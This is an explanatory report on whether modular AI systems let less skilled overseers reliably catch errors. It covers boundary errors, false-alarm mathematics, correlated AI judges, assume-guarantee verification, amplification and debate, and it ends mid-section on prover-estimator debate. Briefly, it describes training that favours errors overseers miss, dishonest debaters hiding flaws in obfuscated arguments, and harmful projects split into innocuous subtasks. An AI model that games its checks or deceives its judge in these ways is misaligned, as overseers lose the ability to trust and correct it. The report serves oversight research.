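# Whether modular AI system architectures let less skilled overseers catch errors reliably

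## The claim and its background

A modular AI system consists of components that each do a narrow job and exchange only limited, specified kinds of output. Programmers have organised ordinary software this way for more than half a century, mainly because it makes large programs easier to write and change. Some AI researchers think it may also let people or weaker AI models check work that they could not judge as a whole, because the work would come in small pieces, each with a plain statement of what it should contain. The question is whether such checking would catch errors reliably.

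*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. It adds that intervening requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it. In this report, an overseer is the person or AI model that checks a system's work and can reject or correct it. A less skilled overseer could not have produced the work and cannot reliably judge it as a whole. Such an overseer therefore lacks much of the understanding that oversight requires, and modularity is supposed to compensate for that.

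### A research assistant in four parts

A person who is often tired might ask an AI research assistant whether iron supplements would help and get a two-page report in reply. The person knows no medicine or statistics, and has to decide whether to trust the report. Stuhlmüller and Byun use a similar question in *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for reasoning.

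Suppose the assistant has four modules. A search module finds studies, and an extraction module copies the dose, the number of participants and the change in fatigue scores from each one. A calculation module pools those figures into a single estimate, which a writing module turns into advice. The reader cannot judge the advice, but can open a study and check whether a figure in the extraction table appears there.

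A module, or component, is a part of a system that people can build, replace and examine separately, and that affects the rest through a stated interface. The interface is everything one module is supposed to pass to another or assume about it. The interface between extraction and calculation, for example, includes the table of figures, the units, the meaning of a blank cell and which column holds the treated group. A specification states what a module or a whole system must do, and the overseer checks the work against it.

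Someone can find a local error by checking one module against its specification. For example, if the extraction module records a dose of 8 milligrams where the study has 80, anyone who compares the two will notice. Finding a boundary error requires considering modules together, or comparing a specification with what was wanted. Suppose a high fatigue score means more fatigue in one study and less in another. The extraction module copies both figures correctly and the calculation module averages them correctly, but the result is meaningless because neither specification mentions the direction of the scale. Or suppose the search module returns randomised trials of iron for fatigue, as specified, but every trial enrolled people with an iron deficiency that the person asking does not have. The advice is then wrong for that person, even though all four modules pass.

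### Four things called modular

The word "modular" covers several arrangements, and evidence about one may not apply to another. The research assistant above is a system of components that run separately, and its calculation module receives only the extraction table.

Decomposition means splitting a task, an answer or an argument into parts that people or models handle or check separately. It is distinct from modular architecture because it doesn't require the system to be built in any particular way. A single model could do all the subtasks in turn while seeing the whole task. In factored cognition, the strictest version of decomposition, each subtask goes to someone who sees little or nothing of the rest.

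Reasoning written in steps can look like the output of a modular system. A model may produce one long text under the headings "search", "extraction", "calculation" and "advice", but nothing prevents the calculation from using a number that doesn't appear under "extraction". The text may also misdescribe how the model reached its answer. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that a model's written thoughts do not always match its internal state.

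Finally, a neural network can have specialised parts. In a "mixture of experts", a routing component sends each input to one or a few of many sub-networks. Training usually determines what each sub-network specialises in, and no lay reader could check the numbers that pass between them. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a system that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. MuZero has one network to represent the state of the game, one to predict how moves change it and one to evaluate positions and propose moves. Its developers trained all three together to maximise reward, so although MuZero seems to contain a separate model of the world, the intermediate states need not mean anything to a person.

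The hope that less skilled overseers can catch errors reliably applies to systems built from components whose interfaces people can read. Experiments that split a task into pieces provide only indirect evidence, since they show what a checker can do with one piece. Specialised parts inside a neural network are hardly relevant unless someone can say what each part is for.

### Where the hope comes from

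The oldest source, Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), is about complex systems in general. It describes two watchmakers whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Tempus has to start again whenever the telephone interrupts him. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit and ten of the larger units into a watch, so he loses only a little work when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, Tempus completes only about 44 of every million attempts, while Hora completes nine in ten of his subassemblies. Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long to make a watch, after allowing for the 111 subassemblies in each of Hora's.

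Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system matters more for checking than the parable, which is about building things. In such a system, the interactions among subsystems are "weak, but not negligible". Over a short time each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and over a long time it depends on them only in an aggregate way. Simon illustrates this with an insulated building whose rooms have thick walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. Once the temperature within each room is even, one thermometer per room is enough to describe temperatures throughout the building.

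That picture is attractive to an overseer, who would need only one reading for each part and could ignore the detail inside. Simon thought that this structure helps people understand complex systems, and that systems without it may largely escape our understanding. But he also remarked that nearly decomposable systems, though common in nature, are a tiny fraction of the systems one could imagine. Near decomposability requires the parts to influence each other only weakly, and a narrow interface does not guarantee that. The reversed fatigue scale passes through a single column of numbers and can still reverse the answer. Boundary errors occur in the relations between details that belong to different parts, and Simon noted that these relations tend to get lost when people describe something in outline, because the outline has no place for them.

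The idea of designing such parts on purpose comes from software engineering. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, generates every version of each line that can be made by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically. In one design, each processing step (reading, shifting, sorting and printing) is a module. Every module then depends on exactly how the lines are laid out in memory, so changing the layout means changing every module. In the other design, each module hides one design decision from the rest, which Parnas called information hiding. Only the storage module depends on the layout, and the others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word.

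Parnas listed three expected benefits of modular programming for programmers: separate groups can work with little communication, change one module drastically without touching others, and study the system one module at a time. Parnas did not argue that an unskilled person could inspect the result, and judged the second of two designs easier to understand but called that judgement subjective. Parnas comes closest to a claim about errors when quoting a 1970 textbook by Gauthier and Pont, according to which engineers can test each module independently and trace faults to particular modules.

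Parnas also concluded that it is almost always a mistake to start dividing a system by its processing steps, which is how the research assistant is divided. Search, extraction, calculation and writing all depend on a shared understanding of what a fatigue score means. A design closer to Parnas's advice would handle fatigue scales in only one module, which would output only converted scores. The reversed scale would then be an error within that module, but finding it would still take someone who can read a fatigue scale.

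Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied these principles to advanced AI. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems, each with a bounded task, call on one another as software services do, in place of the single agent with its own goals that many writers had pictured. Developers can test the components and the assembled system, reuse parts that have worked well and isolate faults. Developers need not understand a component's inner workings, because they can limit what enters and leaves it, and a component cannot pass on information it does not have.

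Drexler imagines overseers getting considerable help from AI tools. In biomedical research, for example, some tools would describe a research plan by its expected consequences for people, and others would direct scarce human attention to likely concerns. Drexler also accepts that stable components can combine into systems that behave unexpectedly, and expects developers to learn which arrangements to avoid, though testing the components alone would not reveal them.

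Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay for Ought gave the idea a motive specific to machine learning. Developers can supervise outcomes, by adjusting a system until its results score well, or process, by judging whether each step is right. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before it had worked because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people to be able to trust AI systems for the same kind of reason. Their sketch of a question-answering system has separate networks for writing search queries, extracting relevant passages and summarising, each trained on human demonstrations or feedback for its own step. They say the central difficulty is breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense independently. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, the writer Holden Karnofsky later took up the idea and credited it mainly to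 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who has also tried to split hard judgements into easier ones in his work on iterated amplification and debate.

Ought's essay acknowledges that training all the components together could undo this. Such end-to-end training can nearly always raise a given score, but it "messes with the meaning of the components". Image recognition and language processing both began with structured systems and switched to end-to-end training because it worked better. A research assistant could thus keep its four labelled components while the contents of its extraction table gradually became a code that improves the final report but that overseers can't read.

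Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule for handing work to AI agents, which they call contract-first decomposition. A delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps splitting the task until each part fits an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. *DelegateEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating personal AI agents, similarly requires whoever divides a task to plan in advance how to demonstrate completion.

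The rule assumes that the splitting eventually ends, but the proposal includes no experiment to show that it does. Its example of a task that is hard to verify is open-ended research, which needs either a very trustworthy agent or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. Where the delegator lacks expertise and tools do not help, Tomašev and colleagues would send the check to a third party, such as a certified human expert or a specialised auditing agent. They also note that malicious users can break a harmful project into harmless-looking subtasks, so that the intent shows only when someone combines the results. Finer splitting also means more requests for approval, which overseers may begin to grant by habit.

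### Three claims in one

The hope that a less skilled overseer can supervise a modular system rests on three separate claims.

The ease claim is that each part is easier to check than the whole. This is plausible for the extraction table but much less so for the search module, whose worst error is leaving a study off the list. The reader would have to know the literature or repeat the search to notice the omission.

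The coverage claim is that every important error shows up in some check. Boundary errors are the obvious threat to this claim. A designer can add a check for them, such as having someone confirm that all the fatigue scales run the same way, but that person has to understand both sides of the boundary. Better coverage may therefore make checking harder.

The combination claim is that the separate verdicts together give a sound verdict on the whole. The simplest way to combine them is the weakest-link rule, which accepts the whole only if every part is accepted. Under this rule, a good report is rejected if even one part is rejected by mistake. Another difficulty is correlated errors, which several modules or checkers make for the same reason. If the extraction module and its checker run on the same AI model, they may misread the same table in the same way, and the check then adds little.

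### What "reliably" has to mean

According to Gaube and colleagues, successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Two rates describe an overseer's performance: the share of real errors caught (the detection rate) and the share of correct work rejected (the false alarm rate). Either rate is easy to perfect alone, since an overseer can catch every error by rejecting everything or avoid every false alarm by accepting everything.

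Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports are wrong, and that an overseer rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the good ones. The overseer then rejects 45 wrong reports and 95 good ones, so about two out of three rejections are mistakes. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much work it takes to redo a good report. Crediting modularity with the result also requires knowing how well the same overseer does on the undivided report with the same time and tools. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can introduce errors of their own and that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

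The hardest requirement is to catch errors that training has selected to look right. If developers reward the research assistant when its overseer approves, training makes the errors that the overseer notices rarer and reinforces those that the overseer misses. Ought describes the underlying problem as a measure that does not fully separate what seems good from what is good. A detection rate measured on typing slips, or on mistakes that an experimenter has planted, can then greatly overstate how many of the remaining errors the overseer would catch. Dividing the system into modules does not remove this pressure, because when developers reward each module for passing its own check, training favours the errors that the check misses.

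## What follows mathematically from checking parts separately

Even if the ease claim is true, so that an overseer judges each part of a system better than the whole, the detection rate for the whole system still depends on how many of its errors lie within single parts. We can calculate the size of this effect with elementary probability.

### The overall detection rate

Let f be the share of all errors that are boundary errors, c the overseer's detection rate for local errors and d the detection rate for boundary errors. Out of every 100 errors, 100(1 − f) are local, and the overseer catches a fraction c of them. The other 100f are boundary errors, and the overseer catches a fraction d of those. The overall detection rate is therefore

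(1 − f)c + fd

In this invented example, a novice who reads the research assistant's report as a whole catches 20% of its errors. Checking one module at a time, the same novice catches 70% of local errors and 5% of boundary errors. Local errors make up 70% of all errors and boundary errors make up 30%, so the overall detection rate is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 50.5%. Checking by module more than doubles the novice's detection rate, but the novice still misses about half the errors.

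| Case (invented numbers) | f | c | d | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 50.5% |
| Perfect local checks | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 71.5% |
| Much better boundary checks | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 64% |
| Finer splitting | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 45% |

With the starting values of c and d, modular checking beats the 20% rate as long as boundary errors make up less than about 77% of the total. Making it reliable is much harder. Even a novice who caught every local error would catch only 71.5% of all errors, and could reach 90% only if boundary errors were no more than about a tenth of the total. Software researchers have measured the share of interface faults in real programs, which gives a rough idea of f.

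The last row of the table shows why smaller parts are not always better. A designer might split the extraction module into one that copies numbers and another that identifies the fatigue scale. Each would be easier to check, but pairing a number with the wrong scale would become a boundary error.

The value of f also changes as people fix the errors they find. Out of 1,000 errors in the starting case, the novice catches 505 and leaves 210 local and 285 boundary errors, so the boundary share rises from 30% to 58%. A second round with the same detection rates would catch only about a third of the remaining errors. Training a system to pass its checks also raises the boundary share.

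### One rejection for the whole

Suppose the report has 20 parts and the overseer wrongly rejects 5% of correct parts, with each mistake independent of the others. Under the weakest-link rule, an entirely correct report passes only if all 20 parts pass. The probability of that is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the overseer rejects nearly two out of three entirely correct reports.

The rule also makes detection look better than it is. If each wrong report contains one error and the other rates stay as before, the overseer rejects just over 80% of wrong reports, but often because of a false alarm about a correct part. If 50 of 1,000 reports are wrong, the overseer rejects about 41 of them and 609 of the 950 good ones. A rejected report then has about a 6% chance of being wrong, barely more than the 5% chance before checking.

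To keep the false alarm rate for the whole report at 5%, the overseer would need a rate of about 0.26% on each part. The overseer could achieve that by being more lenient, but would then miss more errors. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this trade-off in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, which studied AI models that check mathematical solutions step by step. They adjusted the models' internal states to make them stricter or more lenient. When they applied the same adjustment to every solution, stricter models found more errors but accepted fewer correct solutions. A selective version, which first estimated whether a solution was likely to be correct, did better overall.

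A standard simplification treats the overseer's suspicion of a part as a score that follows a bell curve, with the same spread for correct and faulty parts but a higher average for faulty ones. Under this assumption, an overseer who catches 70% of local errors with a 5% false alarm rate would catch only about 26% at a false alarm rate of 0.26%. The overall detection rate would fall to 20%, even with d still at 5%. That is no better than a novice would do by reading the undivided report, if the novice also rejects 5% of good reports.

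Requiring two flags before rejecting a report would cut false rejections from 64% to about 26%. But a report with only one error would still pass 38% of the time even if the overseer caught the error, because the overseer would have flagged no other part. A more promising remedy is to have a more skilled reviewer re-examine the flagged parts. A correct report with 20 parts gets one false flag on average, so the reviewer would usually have little to check.

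Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built a second look of this kind into an AI proof checker. One model rewrites a proof as self-contained modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks them separately. Because these checks also flag typos and harmless ambiguities, a further step reviews the flags before giving a verdict. The procedure can run several times, and one rejection is enough to reject the proof. Barkallah and colleagues point out that extra runs can only add flags, so they tend to catch more errors but also reject more correct proofs.

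### Checkers with the same blind spots

Having several people or models check the same part can also raise c. If three checkers each miss 30% of errors independently, all three miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of errors.

Now suppose that 20 of those 30 percentage points come from blind spots that all three checkers share, such as a statistical trap that none of them has learned about. Each checker also independently misses one in eight of the remaining errors (10 points out of 80), so all three miss only about another 0.16% of all errors. Just over 20% of errors still get through, and adding more checkers with the same blind spots could never bring the figure below 20%.

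The correlation between two checkers' misses in this invented example is about 0.58. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a similar value in real AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were each 91–93% accurate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

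Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. The three frontier models count as about 1.4 independent judges. Ten smaller open-weight judges, with an average correlation of 0.21, count as about 3.5. These figures measure the independent statistical information in the votes and do not predict how many errors a group would catch.

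Other studies also find overlapping errors, but their results differ on whether models from the same developer overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But in the newer tests by Hossain and colleagues, frontier models from different companies overlapped about as much as three Gemini models did. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. Programmers who write the same program separately can also make coinciding mistakes, and a safety assessment has the same weakness if its pieces of evidence share a source.

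Errors of frontier and open-weight models had a correlation of only about 0.07, so a less skilled overseer may catch errors that a second strong one would miss. But independence does not make up for low accuracy. A majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of 11.

Correlated false alarms do less harm than independent ones. If the overseer's false alarms on all 20 parts fell on the same 5% of correct reports, 95% of correct reports would pass, compared with 36% if the false alarms were independent.

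### When local checks prove a global property

Formal verification, or proving that a system has a precisely stated property, gives the overseer a systematic way to check the boundaries between modules. Its tools include model checkers, programs that examine every state a system can reach. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of modules, so researchers looked for ways to check modules separately. One is assume-guarantee reasoning, which Giannakopoulou (2012) traces to work in the early 1980s by Jones, by Pnueli, and by Misra and Chandy.

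Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, give the simplest version of the rule. For two modules M1 and M2, an assumption A and a desired property P:

1. M1 guarantees P whenever the rest of the system satisfies A.
2. M2 satisfies A, whatever the rest of the system does.
3. Therefore M1 and M2 together guarantee P.

*On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) proves that this kind of rule is sound. Any behaviour of the combined system must be possible for both modules. Any behaviour M2 allows satisfies A, and any behaviour M1 allows satisfies P if A holds, so every behaviour of the combined system satisfies P.

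Cobleigh and colleagues illustrate the method with a communication channel. The Input module receives an item, sends it to the Output module and waits for an acknowledgement before accepting another. Output receives the item, emits it and then acknowledges. The desired property is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input. Input cannot guarantee this alone, because it doesn't control what Output does. It can guarantee it under the assumption that Output emits exactly one item between each sending and the next acknowledgement, and nothing at any other time. Output satisfies this assumption, so the channel has the property.

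If Output instead acknowledges each item before emitting it, Input can accept a second item before the first has come out. Output still emits every item and may look fine on its own, but checking it against the assumption reveals the fault.

The same method would catch the reversed fatigue scale in the research assistant. Let P be the property that a positive pooled estimate means less fatigue, and let A be the assumption that every row of the extraction table uses a scale on which higher scores mean more fatigue. The calculation module can guarantee P if A holds, but the extraction module violates A when it copies a reversed scale unchanged. Writing down A turns a boundary error into a local one, which reduces f. A less skilled overseer could check A with a description of each scale, but someone must first realise that the scale's direction matters. If P did not mention whom the advice was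 for, no choice of A would catch the problem with the trials of iron-deficient people.

Longer chains work the same way, with each module's guarantee serving as the next one's assumption. Namjoshi and Trefler warn that circular assumptions can lead to false conclusions. For example, if two reference tables are copied from each other, each is accurate if the other is, but both can be wrong. Some circular rules are sound, including those in which each module's guarantee at a given moment relies on the other's guarantee only at earlier moments.

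Much of the skill therefore goes into choosing the assumptions, which must be strong enough for the first module to do its job but weak enough for the second to satisfy. Cobleigh and colleagues wrote in 2003 that the human effort required had limited the method's practical impact, and they automated the choice. Their program proposes an assumption, runs both checks and uses any counterexample to revise the assumption, repeating this until it proves the property or finds a real violation. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) notes that the learned assumption is often much smaller than the module it describes, which would also help an overseer with limited time.

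Automation has not made decomposition reliably better than checking the whole system, though. *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008) tried every way of dividing each system it studied in two, using two verification tools. Separate checking could handle larger systems than checking the whole in only a few cases, and those systems were only slightly larger. Automatic methods also need formal descriptions of the modules and of the desired property, so people still have to decide what the system should do. AI models may increasingly help write these descriptions. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), GPT-5, a model from August 2025, produced specifications that passed a model checker in 7 of 26 cases. Newer models may do better, but passing a model checker does not show that a specification expresses what its users want.

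For AI agents, some assumptions are simple enough for a lay overseer to read. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must issue refunds only within an authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. A program can monitor the actions this guarantee covers. An equally clear guarantee that an agent "gives sound medical advice" would be much harder to write.

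AI modules also tend to meet their guarantees only most of the time. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks for agents and calculates how their probabilities combine. If the layers' guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, even if their failures are correlated. Three layers at 99% each therefore give at least 97%. By the same reasoning, the lower bound for 20 modules at 99% each is only 80%. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are hard to estimate for language-model agents, and that in classical assume-guarantee reasoning a guarantee gives no assurance once its assumption fails.

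### Measuring accuracy without finding each error

Partial judgements can also be combined soundly when nobody can write a full set of assumptions, if the aim is more modest. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but may be able to rule out heart disease. Yin and colleagues show how to estimate an AI system's average accuracy from such judgements alone.

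Suppose each question has K options, one of them correct, and a different specialist is responsible for each option. The organisers pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" reveals the correct option, and a "no" rules one out. The estimate uses only the questions with a "no" and assumes the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. Choosing the specialist at random ensures this, provided the specialists answer correctly.

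Let A now stand for the AI system's accuracy. When the system is right, its answer never matches the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, its answer matches with probability 1/(K − 1). The share of answers that avoid the ruled-out option, q, is therefore on average

q = 1 − (1 − A)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives the estimator:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

In an invented example, the AI system answers 300 questions with four options each and picks the ruled-out option 30 times. Then q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. That implies about 90 wrong answers, but the specialists have identified only 30 of them. The other wrong answers, about 60, are among the 270 that no specialist contradicted, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the correct ones. With K options, the method identifies on average only one in K − 1 errors.

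The estimate depends heavily on the sampling assumption. If specialists instead ruled out the most tempting wrong option, and the AI system tended to choose that option too, there might be 60 matches instead of 30. The estimate would then fall to 40%, even though the system's true accuracy was still 70%.

The method also needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels as ordinary marking to reach the same precision, according to a formula that Yin and colleagues derive. In this example, that is nearly four times as many. In a test with ten-option questions, the method's estimates from 300 labels averaged 77% over three runs, close to the 78% measured on the full dataset, but their standard deviation between runs was 12 percentage points. The experiments generated the specialists' judgements from known answers, so they tested the statistics but not whether real specialists rule options out correctly.

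An overseer could use an estimate of this kind to judge whether a system is too inaccurate to use, or which of two versions is better, but a patient could not use it to judge whether to trust a particular answer. The method also does not carry over directly to module checks. Random selection gives every wrong option the same chance of being exposed, so specialists can estimate how many errors they have missed from the ones they find. Local checks can miss a reversed fatigue scale every time, and overseers cannot infer how often that happens from the number of local errors found.

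## Whether hard judgements can be split into easy ones

The calculations so far assume that the work is already divided into parts. An overseer facing a hard judgement, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, first needs it divided into easier ones. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI published two related proposals, iterated amplification and debate, for doing this with help from the AI models under supervision. In both, people judge only small questions, and the method uses those judgements to settle large ones.

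### One person and many copies of a model

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification as a way to train a model on questions that no person can answer alone. It works in a loop:

1. A person receives a question and puts a useful subquestion to a copy of the model.
2. After reading the reply, the person asks more subquestions and then answers the original question.
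3. The model trains on many such questions and answers until it can answer similar questions directly.
4. The person starts again with harder questions and copies of the improved model.

At first the model's replies are random, so the person can answer only questions that don't need its help. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies, which saves human time.

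One of the test tasks amounts to following a card through repeated shuffles. Suppose a machine shuffles 64 cards the same way each time, and the person needs to know where the fifth card will be after 40 shuffles. The person can ask a model where it will be after 20 shuffles, then where a card starting from that position will be after 20 more. A model that can handle 20 shuffles can therefore help answer questions about 40.

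Christiano and colleagues tried five tasks of this kind. The model learned them almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting procedure for each task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

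For real tasks, they assume that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. For the transit system, copies could separately estimate construction costs, likely delays and the service that different groups would get. The improvement can be small, since the model can learn even from an answer that is 10% better. The person still has to weigh cost against service, though, which may be the hardest part of the original question. An overseer of the finished model also has no parts to inspect, because training does not preserve the split, and the model may learn to answer each question as a whole.

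### Settling a dispute with one small check

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed making two models compete. Both answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model said the most useful true things, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

The example of counting prime numbers shows how one small check could settle a large question. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose a debater, Alice, claims there are seven. She must then give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to seven. At least one count must be wrong, so her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

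| Range in dispute | Alice's count of primes | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to add small numbers and notice at the end that 15 is 3 × 5. For a range of a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 halvings. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false count to choose. The judge leaves nearly all of the argument unchecked, and trusts it because Bob had a strong incentive to attack the weakest point. This also avoids the false alarms that build up from checking 20 parts separately.

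Irving and colleagues relate debate to a result in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. Let H be an efficient judge, meaning one whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice can win a debate about a question q if

there is a statement x₁ such that, for every reply x₂, there is a statement x₃ such that … H accepts (q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …).

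Without any debate, H can settle only problems that are easy to solve (the class P). One statement from Alice extends this to problems whose answers are easy to check (NP), and each further round extends it again. If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate reaches every problem in PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take an extremely long time. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. By the theorem, each such problem has an efficient judge with which perfect play by the debaters gives the right answer.

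The theorem assumes perfect play, which requires debaters with unlimited computing power, and a judge who applies a fixed procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues therefore treat it as an analogy. They worry that human judges may stick to what they already believe, or may lack the concepts needed to follow a sophisticated argument. Narrowing a debate to one consideration works well if the considerations add up, as the counts of primes do, but it may not work for evidence that people have to weigh together.

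Random processes are also hard to judge one step at a time. Suppose the debaters must describe a typical series of 100 coin tosses, and a dishonest one presents 100 heads. No single step is wrong, because any toss can land heads, but a fair coin would almost never land heads 100 times in a row. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural debate about such processes.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

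Bob could expose Alice's false count only because he knew which half was wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often exploit cases in which nobody knows which part is wrong. They asked people to debate physics questions in front of less knowledgeable judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes the questions as simple but counterintuitive, and taken mostly from the book *Thinking Physics*.

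Barnes and Christiano first repaired several other weaknesses in the rules. One was the boundary error, in which a debater makes correct claims that are misleading together. They responded by letting the debaters also dispute which answer the claims supported. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which reach a false conclusion through many steps, only a few of which are wrong. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false without being able to say which steps are at fault.

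The number 91 illustrates this. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 must have smaller factors, although the calculation does not show what they are. If 91 is not prime, at least one of its factors must be between 2 and 9, so a dishonest debater could still argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. The second claim is false, which anyone can check by dividing 91 by 7.

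Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody is known to have factored it. A quick test shows that it has factors. If a dishonest debater claims it has none and divides the possible factors into a million ranges, the other debater would have to find a factor to say which range contains one. A judge who examines one range at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

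A judge might learn to distrust arguments that depend on searching for factors. However, Barnes and Christiano also describe a recipe that works with ordinary statements. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a related statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and claims that:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second is false, because it leads from something true to something false. A debater who does not know whether A is true cannot tell which claim is wrong, and neither can an opponent with the same knowledge. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way with new uncertain statements, which gives four claims with one false, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, still with only one false. A judge who checked 50 of them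 at random would have about a 5% chance of finding it.

The false claim is a local error, and an overseer who could judge all 1,024 claims would find it. But debate was attractive because it was meant to make judging every claim unnecessary. An honest argument can also need many steps, and the judge may be unable to tell it from one that contains a false claim. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, each with around 30 claims, the debaters never disagreed about a final claim by more than roughly 100% against 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest debater.

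Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or if its conclusion holds unless the argument has many flaws. In complexity terms, debaters with realistic computing power would let the judge settle only problems in a class called MA, in which one party writes out a proof and the judge checks it using random choices. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Amplification has a similar weakness, since a person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer. Telling good splits from bad ones may then require expanding the entire tree of subquestions.

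### Estimating where a flaw might be

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form the judge could check. In a debate about computer code, they would have to document how and why every piece works.

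Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the short debate and changed Bob's job:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge directly.

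In each round, Alice's score depends on how Bob's estimate for the current claim differs from the estimate implied by his new probabilities for its subclaims. She gains points if the two differ in the direction she predicted and loses points if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. She therefore gains very little, and Bob does not have to find the flaw.

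Bob could use the same tactic against a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if misjudging each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε, even if the mistakes are correlated.

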